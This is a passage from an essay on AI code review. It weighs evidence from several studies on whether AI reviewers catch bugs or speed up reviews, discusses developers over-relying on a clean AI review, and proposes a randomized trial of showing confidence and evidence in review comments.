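This makes one of CRBugBench's results look optimistic. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% is by design, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. To get 82.1%, they assume that people would search as hard with an AI reviewer as without one, but in the experiment people didn't. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has finished. The experiment used GPT-4, though, which was far weaker than current models, and a better AI reviewer leaves fewer bugs for people to miss.

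The study at Beko, also from 2024, covered 4,335 pull requests from everyday work on three projects. The AI reviewed 1,568 of these pull requests. After the company introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two projects but roughly halved in the third. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the overall increase. The AI left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. Human reviewers left 0.28, about as many as before, so the tool didn't replace their comments.

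In a stronger test in July 2023, Google randomly turned AutoCommenter on for about half of its developers and left it off for the rest. The tool had no detectable effect on how long reviews took, how many rounds they needed or how much time developers spent on them. Developers who had the tool did write code slightly faster.

Developers report larger benefits. Of those who answered Newman and colleagues' question about speed, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. The tools of 2026 are much better than AutoCommenter was in 2023, so both results could be right. But people often misjudge how long their own work takes, so a survey can't establish whether reviews actually got faster.

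In the same survey, 45% of respondents said that at least half the time they saw AI comments that the author hadn't engaged with. One interviewee blamed an early version of the review bot, saying it had been so noisy that people would continue to ignore the bot. Another said that authors sometimes discount a review when they see that no human wrote it. A third described the opposite problem, in which people change correct code because of a wrong comment that sounds sensible.

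### What a clean review is worth

If an AI reviewer finds nothing, people may stop looking for problems themselves. A developer at Beko worried that reviewers would ignore a change because they would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

A clean review can usefully lower the risk of a serious bug, but some risk remains. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug and a reviewer catches 64% of them, the share Opus 5 caught of the bugs that had escaped human review. The other 36 get a clean review. If 700 of the 900 sound changes also get one, then 36 of the 736 changes with a clean review still contain a serious bug. That is about 5%, half the 10% rate before review. The remaining risk would be higher on a large private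 codebase, where reviewers find fewer bugs.

Developers seem aware of the danger. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents offered helpful strategies for most of the main problems with AI review, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but not for this one.

OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later need a bug fix, which suggests that its reviewer prevents more defects than developers miss by relying on it too much. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and the models that write its code have also improved, which could explain some of the decline.

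### A trial of confidence and evidence

None of these studies tested whether developers do better when a comment shows how sure the reviewer is and what it found. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues varied which review people received, and Google's varied whether they had the tool. To answer the question, a trial would have to keep the findings the same and change only how the comments present them.

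One AI reviewer could produce all the findings, along with a calibrated confidence level and the evidence for each. Chance would then decide which of four versions a team sees:

| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Without confidence** | The bare claim | The claim, what the reviewer observed and what it couldn't check |
| **With confidence** | The claim, marked as confirmed or suspected | Everything |

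Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individual developers, because an author and a human reviewer read the same comments. If they saw different versions, one could share the evidence with the other.

The share of comments that developers act on would be a poor main outcome, because a reasonable concern often leads to no code change. The researchers could instead have experts establish which findings were correct, then measure how often developers fixed the real defects and left sound code alone. They should also record how long developers spent on each comment and check which bugs found in the following months came from changes in the trial.

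The researchers would need a separate measurement of developers' later attention. After three months, for example, they could give every team comments in the same format and compare how often developers opened them and checked their claims. If teams that had seen only bare claims ignored more of the correct comments than other teams did, the bare claims had probably made them less attentive. This would also help estimate the loss of attention that the earlier calculations had to assume.

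Such a trial would have to be large because serious defects are rare. Suppose 2% of changes lead to a serious bug when developers see claims without evidence, and 1.5% do when they see the evidence too. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 11,000 changes in each group, and more in practice because changes by the same team resemble one another. Google's developers send tens of thousands of changes through review every day, so a company of that size could run the trial. A smaller company could still measure whether authors make the right decision about each comment, which takes far fewer changes.

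The trial would withhold information from some teams, which could do harm if the defect is serious. To limit this, the trial could reveal the reviewer's confidence and evidence as soon as the author has answered a comment, before the change merges. The researchers would still record the author's first decision, and the author of the payment change would learn what the reviewer had found before any customer paid twice.
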